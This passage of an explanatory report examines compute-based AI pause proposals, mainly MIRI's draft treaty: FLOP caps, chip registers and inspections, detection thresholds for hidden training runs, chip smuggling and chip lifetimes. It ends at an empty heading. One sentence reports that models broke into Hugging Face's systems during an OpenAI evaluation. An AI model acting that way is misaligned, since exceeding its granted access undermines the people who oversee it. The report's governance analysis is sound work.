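# How distributed training, used chips, new processors and better algorithms could erode a compute-based AI pause

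## What a compute-based pause limits and how it is checked

A compute-based pause forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Governments would enforce it by tracking the specialised chips used for training, roughly as nuclear inspectors track uranium. No such pause is in force anywhere, but researchers have drafted several, one of them with articles and commentary, and in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to argue publicly that development should slow down. How long a pause would hold depends on hardware and software, which change every year.

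### Training, running and counting

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. A training run sets these numbers. The computer takes a batch of examples (mostly text, for a language model), has the model predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. This first long run on general data is called pre-training. Post-training is any further training, whether fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

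Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its parameters. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of one), and inference takes about two. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10 billion × 17 trillion operations, or about 10^24. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes 20 trillion, so the training run uses as much computation as some fifty billion answers. Because training and inference are distinct, a pause can forbid new training and still let people use existing models. Telling the two apart from outside is harder, since a popular model may need as many chips to answer questions as it needed for training.

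The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and is usually compared with that of the H100, a chip from the American company NVIDIA that performs at most 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. Chips never reach their maximum speed in real training, and the share they do reach is called utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time takes about 290 H100s.

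### Why computation is the thing to limit

The drafters of a pause want to limit the capability of the finished model, but nobody can predict that with confidence before a training run, and after the run the dangerous model already exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would have preferred a limit on capability and settled for computation as a proxy. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers nobody thought to test for, whereas computation is an objective quantity that regulators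 can act on early. They concede that memory speed and the links between chips also matter to training, but argue that these vary too much from system to system to serve as a clear trigger.

Inspectors can check a limit on compute only if they can find the chips, which is easier because the chips are expensive, needed in large numbers and made by few companies. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and frontier training takes thousands. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come exclusively from the Dutch firm ASML. Moving one of those machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 article by members of a research group that favours a pause. The largest data centres are also easy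 to spot, and Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to know already where they are.

Sources disagree about how easy training runs are to detect. The Mint article says that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect, but that a run well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the owner would have to pass all of them off as doing something else. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, thinks AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). Much of the disagreement disappears once the size of the run is specified. For a frontier run, an inspector is looking for a very large industrial site. At 10^24 FLOP, the 290 chips calculated above would fit in fewer than forty ordinary eight-chip servers, so a cap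 set that low loses much of the advantage of visibility and has to rely on records of who owns the chips.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, the most detailed text available, prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, used about three times as much, and MIRI counts some 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The drafters deliberately set the cap below current practice because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and because better methods keep increasing what each unit of computation can achieve.

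The draft agreement sets a separate limit for models that predate it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had released the weights for anyone to download. Because an agreement cannot take back released weights, the draft limits how much people may improve them. It treats all further training of an older model as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 FLOP and the cap are allowed with prior approval, and smaller runs need none.

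Inference on existing models stays legal too. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same design, justifies this on the grounds that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If a model were that dangerous, inspectors would have to watch every small group of chips able to run it, which may be prohibitively difficult. The premise needs regular rechecking. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. The incident fell well short of catastrophe, but it came closer than anything the drafters knew of in 2025.

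Chips can work in several number formats, and they run faster in less precise ones. Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the raw number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher, so that developers cannot reduce a training run's counted compute by switching formats.

Under the draft, checking these limits starts with tracking chips. Any group of chips faster than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a declared facility. At 40 per cent utilisation, a single group small enough to stay unregistered would need about five years to finish a training run at the cap. Chips count as a group if they share a location, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. Each country has 120 days to find and consolidate its groups and hand over a register of chip locations, types, quantities and, where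 available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The draft also places chip production under monitoring, so new chips enter the system at the factory.

Under the draft, anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors can ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if it worries them. To find undeclared sites, the draft relies on purchase and supply records, electricity use, national intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice "challenge" inspections, which are borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention.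 The draft also restricts research that would undermine the cap.

The on-site inspectors make up for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet ready for enforcement, such as meters inside the chip or cryptographic proof of what a chip has computed. The MIRI draft can begin without these tools, but it then needs more intrusive inspections and more staff. If a facility cannot show what its chips are doing, it must shut down.

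The United States and China would run the system through two bodies, neither of which exists. The two countries would form the initial Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other members. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General with a four-year term would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. Either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would declare itself bound without joining, as it does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft allows sanctions against a violator and, as a last resort, cyber or military strikes on the facility.

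### Other caps, and laws that only impose duties

Two years earlier, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21 upward. Unlike MIRI's treaty, it would ban possessing and using models above the ceiling as well as developing them. Taken literally, this would have required shutting down GPT-4. Its provisions for checking compliance are much weaker than MIRI's. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate an agency later. The treaty also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations without saying how to convert the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic used in modern training, which leaves a loophole developers could exploit.

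In their paper on a "Compute Pause Button", Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building much of the limit into the hardware. Chips would have a ceiling on total FLOP, need a renewable licence to keep working, or be unable to connect to chips outside a fixed set. A registry and checks on buyers would cover the supply chain. As examples of initial ceilings, they mention 10^25 FLOP, and 10^20 FLOP/s for a group of chips. The second is equal to about 100,000 H100s, whereas MIRI's limit is 16. They acknowledge that the hardware mechanisms in particular need more work. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four name no threshold, and the caps in the other four range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

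Some newer proposals distinguish between training and inference instead of counting FLOP. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for customers. The Mint article proposes halting production of chips that can train models and making only chips that run approved models.

Laws already in force use the same unit to trigger safety duties, but they let developers continue training above the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and requires published safety information and incident reports, with heavier duties for the largest companies. A bill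 pending in the US Senate also defines advanced AI by 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation. Both laws rely on developers to report the size of their training runs, and neither sends inspectors to count chips. A pause could use the laws' definitions but would have to create its own inspectorate.

The chip numbers below assume 100 days of training at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

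| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed | What happens above this line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1, for about a month | Regulation (Miotti) |
| 10^22 | 3 | Prior approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10^23 | 29 | Ban on post-training (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10^24 | 290 | Ban on all training (Scher and colleagues; Miotti) |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | Ban, as an example (Al Ramiah and colleagues); duties under the EU AI Act |
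| 10^26 | 29,000 | Duties under California's SB 53 |

### Where things stand in December 2026

The calls of 2026 mostly ask for something short of a pause. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to use them yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and in September called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop the technology first. His November proposals for legislation include risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors.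 UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next flagship model from November to January, and that OpenAI's leaders had proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people.

The closest proposal to an AI pause in Congress is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented in September. It would ban superintelligence outright and halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, which is hard to know before training. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass that Congress.

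President Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposes any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. His government would hold one of the two vetoes in MIRI's design. He has since published an accord of voluntary commitments with six American companies. The four commitments that the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists concern internal controls and outside assessment. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In MIRI's staged path to adoption, such channels come well before any limit on training.

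### What the design takes for granted

An agreement along MIRI's lines would work only while large training runs need many chips in one place, or at least joined by fast links. The draft covers distant groups of chips that work on one job, but if ordinary connections were enough to link them, inspectors would have no large site to look for. The chips must also be findable, including those bought before there was a register. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's stock.

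The chips must also be of a known kind. A rule written in H100-equivalents suits processors that do conventional arithmetic and come from a handful of factories, but it may not accurately measure the capacity of a machine that computes in some other way. Finally, a given capability must continue to require about as much computation as it does when the cap is set. In the past this requirement has fallen, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it drops to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train when the agreement is signed would take 10^23 a little over two years later, and 29 chips could train it in 100 days.

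## What counts as failure and how to measure the margin

In that example nobody breaks the cap, yet the pause no longer prevents what its drafters wanted to prevent. A pause can also fail if someone trains above the cap and inspectors don't notice. It can fail even without any dangerous training, if the parties stop believing they would catch a cheater and abandon the agreement. Inspectors who watch for only one of these failures could miss the others, because each shows up in a different measurement.

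### What to measure for each failure

For a hidden run above the cap, inspectors need to know how many FLOP undeclared chips could perform before anyone finds them. That depends on how small a site they can detect. *How to Catch a GPU* introduces the term "enforcement breaking point" for the size at which a policy stops working, and estimates it at about 10,000 H100-equivalents for finding hidden sites. A site that large draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of many ordinary commercial buildings. The estimate rests on one open analysis, in which software for classifying satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that the owner is not trying to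 hide the site, and the paper does not rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Inspectors have to measure capability per unit of computation to detect lawful training runs that produce overly capable models, since counting chips won't reveal them. This means testing new models trained below the cap against older ones trained above it. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for such tests on models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. If the results are alarming, the Director-General can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

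Forecasts cannot yet replace the tests. Companies use "scaling laws" to estimate from small experiments how accurately a larger model will predict text, but MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that this accuracy does not translate directly into abilities, and that the laws assume unchanged algorithms and data. The drafters therefore describe their thresholds as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available at signing, and that 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody checks the methods, is too little even with the results of banned research.

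Confidence in a pause depends on what the parties believe about each other, so what matters is the largest hidden training run that a suspicious rival cannot rule out. That run may be far larger than the best estimate. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that weak verification does less to deter cheating, makes cheating harder to stop, and gives honest parties a reason to cheat first. This argument assumes that states can tell when verification is weak, and that without good verification each fears being the only one to comply.

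Nuclear history supports only part of this. Inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived, and governments responded by making inspections much stronger. They had time because every secret programme that inspections missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. The parties to an AI agreement may be less patient. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

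### The margin as a formula

One multiplication gives the size of run that an evader could manage:

effective compute = working unregistered chips × speed × utilisation × time × distribution efficiency × algorithmic gain

| Factor | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Working unregistered chips | AI chips that still run and that the monitoring body does not track | H100-equivalents |
| Speed | Maximum rate of one H100-equivalent | FLOP/s; 9.9 × 10^14 at 16-bit precision, twice that on chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic |
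| Utilisation | Share of that maximum that the run uses | Fraction from 0 to 1 |
| Time | Length of the run | Seconds; 86,400 to the day |
| Distribution efficiency | Share of the computation that remains useful when a run is spread over several sites | Fraction from 0 to 1; 1 for a single data centre |
| Algorithmic gain | Computation that a given capability required at a reference date, divided by what it requires now | Ratio; 1 at the reference date |

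Multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time gives the physical computation, which an inspector would count against the cap. Multiplying this by distribution efficiency gives the size of the run in one data centre that would have produced an equally good model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates this efficiency from several smaller losses, such as the drift between sites that train separately for a while, and gets values from about 0.8 for two sites down to 0.15 for several hundred. A distributed run can therefore use well over the cap in physical computation and still produce a worse model than a run at the cap in one data centre. Multiplying by the algorithmic gain then gives the effective compute, measured in FLOP at the reference date. For a lawful run at the cap in one data centre, the effective compute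 is 10^24 FLOP multiplied by the gain.

The margin is the amount of computation that the pause is supposed to keep out of reach, divided by the effective compute. With a margin of 10, an evader needs ten times as many chips, ten times as long, or a combination of improvements that multiplies to ten. With a margin of 1, the evader can already reach that amount. Errors also multiply, so if every factor is 1.5 times too low, their product is 11 times too low. To assess the risk of a hidden run, a drafter would start from the best estimate of each factor. To judge whether rivals will keep trusting the agreement, the drafter should use the high estimates. The formula leaves out memory, which limits how large a model the chips can hold. Rahman treats memory as a separate penalty.

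### How quickly unregistered chips reach the thresholds

Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100s, the largest group that may stay unregistered, would take to reach different compute thresholds at 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation. Each chip has a maximum speed of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the group performs 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5, or 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. It reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in 731 days, or two years. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes the five years mentioned earlier. The calculation sets distribution efficiency and algorithmic gain to 1. The table extends it to larger groups and other thresholds, including 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives this as the size of the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4.

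| H100s | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training cap) | 10^24 FLOP (training cap) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 1.6 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, exceeds the training cap of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. A site with 1,000 takes 12 days. Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce the cap, and inspectors who discover such a site after a month are too late to keep it from exceeding the cap.

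The post-training column shows a weaker spot in the draft. In about ten weeks, a single unregistered group of 16 chips can exceed the 10^23 limit on improving older models, if the model fits in the chips' memory. The two-year wait applies only to training a model from scratch.

### The longest training run worth doing

Two years is far longer than developers train today, and they have an economic reason to stop sooner. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting early leaves more time to train, but starting later buys faster chips for the same money. If the speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, then a run of length L that ends at the deadline performs an amount of computation proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is greatest when L = 1/g, so a longer run would perform less computation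 than one that started later on better chips.

Better software and growing budgets also reward waiting, so their growth rates add to that of hardware:

T = 1/(gH + gS + gI)

Here T is the longest useful run in years, and gH, gS and gI are the continuous growth rates of hardware, software and spending. A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so if software becomes three times as efficient each year, gS is ln 3, or about 1.10.

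For recent conditions, Rahman uses yearly growth factors of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for spending. The corresponding rates of 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25 add up to 2.67, which gives a T of about 4.5 months. For a pause, after exchanging messages with the MIRI drafters, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6 per cent for hardware, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for spending. The corresponding rates add up to 0.49, and T rises to about 740 days. The drafters want to stop progress in algorithms and hardware altogether, so these assumptions describe a pause that only partly succeeds.

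A pause therefore makes long, slow runs worthwhile. The same chips perform more than five times as much computation in 740 days as in 4.5 months. The drafters considered two years on 16 H100s "somewhat impractical", but under Rahman's assumptions a run of that length is just short enough to be worthwhile.

The result depends mostly on software, which supplies four-fifths of the total growth rate under the pause. If the research ban failed and software kept improving threefold each year, T would be about ten months. If the ban stopped software progress completely, T would exceed eleven years, and chip failures would probably end the run first. A successful research ban keeps algorithmic gain low, but it also removes the evader's main reason to finish the run quickly.

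The formula gives an upper bound on sensible run lengths, and developers have other concerns, such as releasing a model before their competitors. The formula also assumes that developers cannot add chips during a run. In a later update, Epoch AI left out spending, because developers can now add new chips midway, and estimated a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Under a pause this correction makes little difference, because removing the 3 per cent growth in spending raises T only from 740 to about 790 days.

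Detection matters more. Each extra month gives whistleblowers and inspectors another chance to discover a run, as Rahman acknowledges, but a faster run needs more chips, sites and money, all of which attract attention. If the risk of discovery were 3 per cent a month regardless of the run's size, it would reach 13 per cent over 4.5 months and 52 per cent over two years, and evaders would have good reason to hurry. If the monthly risk instead rose in proportion to the number of chips, a short run on many chips would be about as risky as a long one on few. Inspectors can make long runs in particular riskier by rewarding whistleblowers and repeating checks.

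### Whether the cap is too low

At 16-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match Grok 4's training run. Critics of the draft say this shows that its limits are too strict. They argue that runs as large as Grok 4's have not caused a catastrophe, so the world could safely tolerate larger unregistered groups of chips. If algorithms become ten times better, a limit of 64 H100s would still keep such a run about fifty years away.

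The drafters reply that the runs they want to prevent start at 10^24 FLOP, and that the gap between this cap and today's largest runs is a buffer against better algorithms and uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous. MIRI expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that delay alone would use up a factor of three to nine of the buffer, and MIRI adds that newer data point to faster progress. It also thought frontier models might already be close to some dangerous capabilities, such as doing AI research on their own.

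How long the buffer lasts depends on how much the research ban slows algorithmic progress. The cap is 500 times below Grok 4's training run. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap would match Grok 4 in less than six years. With a gain of 50 per cent a year, it would take about fifteen. The critics' tenfold allowance for better algorithms would last just over two years at the faster rate and less than six at the slower one, so it does not support a margin of fifty years. Their larger group would reach the existing cap of 10^24 in six months.

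A better argument for a higher cap is that inspectors could enforce it more easily. MIRI concedes that a 10^26 run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a 10^24 run on 1,000, and that groups of 16 H100s are probably not reliably monitorable. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Miotti, whose 2023 treaty set the ceiling at 10^24, moved to 10^27 in a 2025 plan, with licences required from 10^25. At the speed and utilisation used in the table, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 740 days takes about 15,800 H100s, enough for satellites to find if they are all in one place. But that cap is twice the largest known run, so it would not have stopped any known model and would leave no buffer. Intermediate caps would still allow runs too small for satellites to find reliably, since 10^25 FLOP takes about 160 chips over the same 740 days and 10^26 takes about 1,600. Raising the cap that far would use up most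 of the buffer, and inspectors would still depend on chip records.

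## Estimating how many used, old and unregistered chips still work

To work out how many working chips are unregistered, inspectors have to take the number of AI chips ever sold and subtract the ones they find in declared facilities and the ones that are dead or destroyed. The result is the first factor in the margin formula. Some of these unregistered chips are lawful, because the draft by Scher and colleagues lets groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside declared facilities.

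Journalists have tried this subtraction for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips by November 2025, while NVIDIA's check of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. The difference does not show where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. A worldwide estimate uses the same subtraction, but every number in it is less certain.

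### The world stock

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's later figures imply a higher total for the end of that year. Its *Changelog* (2026) records the removal of about 1 million H100-equivalents counted by mistake, or around 5 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The smuggling report describes 660,000 as roughly 3 per cent of the stock, which implies a total of about 22 million.

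The stock has grown a great deal since then. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity of all AI chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the 20 to 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become 52 to 57 million by the end of 2026. Sales figures give a similar total. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 14 million H100-equivalents were new that year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which suggests another 35 million in 2026 and a total of about 56 million. Both results are extrapolations, but 55 million is a much better starting point for a drafter today than 15.7 million.

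These figures measure computing speed, and the number of physical chips is smaller. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a July 2026 New York Times article which estimated, also from Epoch AI's figures, that the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips. Newer chips do more work each, so one Google TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Inspectors need both numbers, because they identify individual chips by serial number but the margin depends on the chips' speed.

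Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, so it omits gaming cards and smaller firms' products. It does not subtract retired chips, and it counts chips on delivery, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on. Most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span about a factor of two.

With errors of that size, inspectors could not find hidden chips by subtracting the known ones from totals estimated from public data. One per cent of 55 million H100-equivalents is 550,000, enough for 55 sites of the smallest size that satellites reliably find. Inspectors would need sales records from the chipmakers and server makers, and Scher and colleagues propose collecting these for the previous few years. Inspectors could then count the chips each buyer received and ask to see them.

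Most of the stock should be easy to declare. Epoch AI calculates from its ownership data that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025. The other 29 per cent, some 6 million H100-equivalents, belonged to smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese firms and a large group that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists only as "Other". Inspectors would do most of their searching among these owners. The United States has received 72 per cent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

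### Where untracked chips come from

Data centres release used chips when they upgrade, but they have had few to release so far because most AI chips are new. Of the 55 million H100-equivalents, only about 7 million date from before 2025. The chips sold in 2025 and 2026 will be five years old in 2030 and 2031, so if a pause began soon, the largest wave of retirements would come several years into it. If the chips were on the register when the pause began, inspectors would at least know which ones to track.

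Owners may also replace chips that are still good for training. Most commercial chips spend much of their time running models, and the newest generation is far better at this. The Russian trade article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that one NVIDIA GB300 matches eight H200s at running AI agents on Epoch AI's index of inference performance, although its lead in plain arithmetic is much smaller. The difference comes largely from memory and the links between chips. A company that sells access to agents therefore has good reason to replace its H200s long before they become too slow to train a model near the cap.

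The A100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020, is further along this path. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's tally of publicly known clusters, counts 41,208 A100s and 460,904 chips from the next generation. Such a tally gives little information about resold A100s, because small buyers seldom announce what they own.

Repairing chips that their owners had written off increases the number of working chips without changing sales figures. Scher and colleagues list the repair trade among the things authorities should watch. Published estimates cover smuggling much better than ordinary resale or repair, so a drafter has to account for repair by assuming that fewer chips fail permanently.

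Universities and small companies mostly bought their clusters openly, so their purchases are on record. Scher and colleagues expect national authorities to obtain the academic clusters easily. The difficulty is the number of owners, many of whom may not know they have anything to declare.

Gaming cards are much more common and much weaker. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a high-end card from 2022, has about a sixth of an H100's speed at 16-bit precision and less than a third of its memory. A drafter has to decide whether these cards count as AI chips. If they do, the starting stock must include them.

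### Smuggling into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best-studied source of untracked chips. Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They cite no source for this range. The closest earlier estimate is from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS counted several types of chip, including A100s, and Epoch AI converts its median to about 103,000 H100-equivalents. The bottom of MIRI's range is close to that figure, and the top may allow for smuggling in 2025, but this connection between the estimates is a guess.

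A better-documented estimate, from Epoch AI's April 2026 report, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About three-quarters of this capacity arrived in 2025, when smugglers also moved to newer and faster chips. The median estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity.

Epoch AI's estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The median result is 530,000. The second calculation multiplies an estimated number of sellers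 in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by an estimated volume for each (204 to 12,000 chips a year), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers, which gives 700,000.

The two estimates are close, but their inputs are weak. Two unproven cases, Megaspeed's missing chips and a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for nine-tenths of the computing capacity in the known cases. The detection rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, which alone can change the result eightfold. In the market-based estimate, the volume per seller varies by a factor of nearly 60.

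Customs records offer some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case. Some of these may be the same chips that appear in the indictments. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and considers its count almost certainly too low.

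Analysts can also compare a count of chips with the work the chips do. The newsletter ChinaTalk added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign capacity, and estimated that China had 2.7 million H100-equivalents available. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* then estimated that the country's AI services would need 2.8 million. The second figure relies heavily on guesswork, so the match proves little. An inspector would learn more from a mismatch, since a country whose AI services need far more chips than it has declared must have another source of capacity.

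A pause agreement would oblige China to declare chips smuggled into the country like any others, so they would not automatically be unregistered. Smuggling them broke American export law, but selling them inside China is legal. However, American sales records do not show who owns them now. If China declared 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the median estimate, the United States still could not rule out another 900,000.

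### How long chips last

Researchers disagree about how long AI chips last. Epoch AI says several years but calls exact figures controversial, while Scher and colleagues write of a life cycle of "only a few years". Part of the disagreement comes from confusing when a chip stops working with when a company stops wanting it.

The best-known failure data come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days the company counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about 17 a year for every 100 chips. Software bugs, network cables and other parts caused many of these, although people sometimes quote the total as chip failures. Faulty GPUs accounted for 148 and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory for 72, which together come to about 9 a year for every 100 chips. Even that rate overstates permanent failures, because a chip that stops a run may work again after a restart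 or a repair. Meta did not publish how many chips failed for good.

Meta's chips were also fairly new and heavily used. Older chips may fail more often as they wear out, and lightly used ones may fail less often. Repairing a third of the failed chips would cut a 9 per cent annual loss to 6 per cent.

Companies usually retire chips because of the cost of power and space. An A100 performs about 0.8 trillion FLOP/s per watt at 16-bit precision and an H100 about 1.4 trillion, so the older chip uses about 1.8 times as much electricity for the same work. A data centre with a fixed power supply can therefore earn more by replacing its A100s with H100s.

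Under a pause that restricts new chips, power costs would seldom be a reason to retire old ones. An H100 draws 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $1,000 a year. Electricity for enough A100s to match its speed would cost about $1,800. The extra $800 is small beside the roughly $31,000 that an H100 cost in 2025. However, old chips would make a hidden site easier to find because they use more power for the same work. A site with the speed of 10,000 H100s needs about 7 megawatts for its chips if they are H100s, and nearly 13 if they are A100s.

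Chips take even longer to lose software support. In 2025 NVIDIA dropped the V100, a training chip from 2017, from new versions of its main programming toolkit. If it treats later chips the same way, the A100 will lose support around 2028 and the H100 around 2030. The old software keeps working, so an owner loses new features and security fixes but can still train a model. The loss of updates also creates a problem for inspectors, because Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with security updates, and a chip that no longer gets updates would never receive the tracking.

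### How fast the pool shrinks

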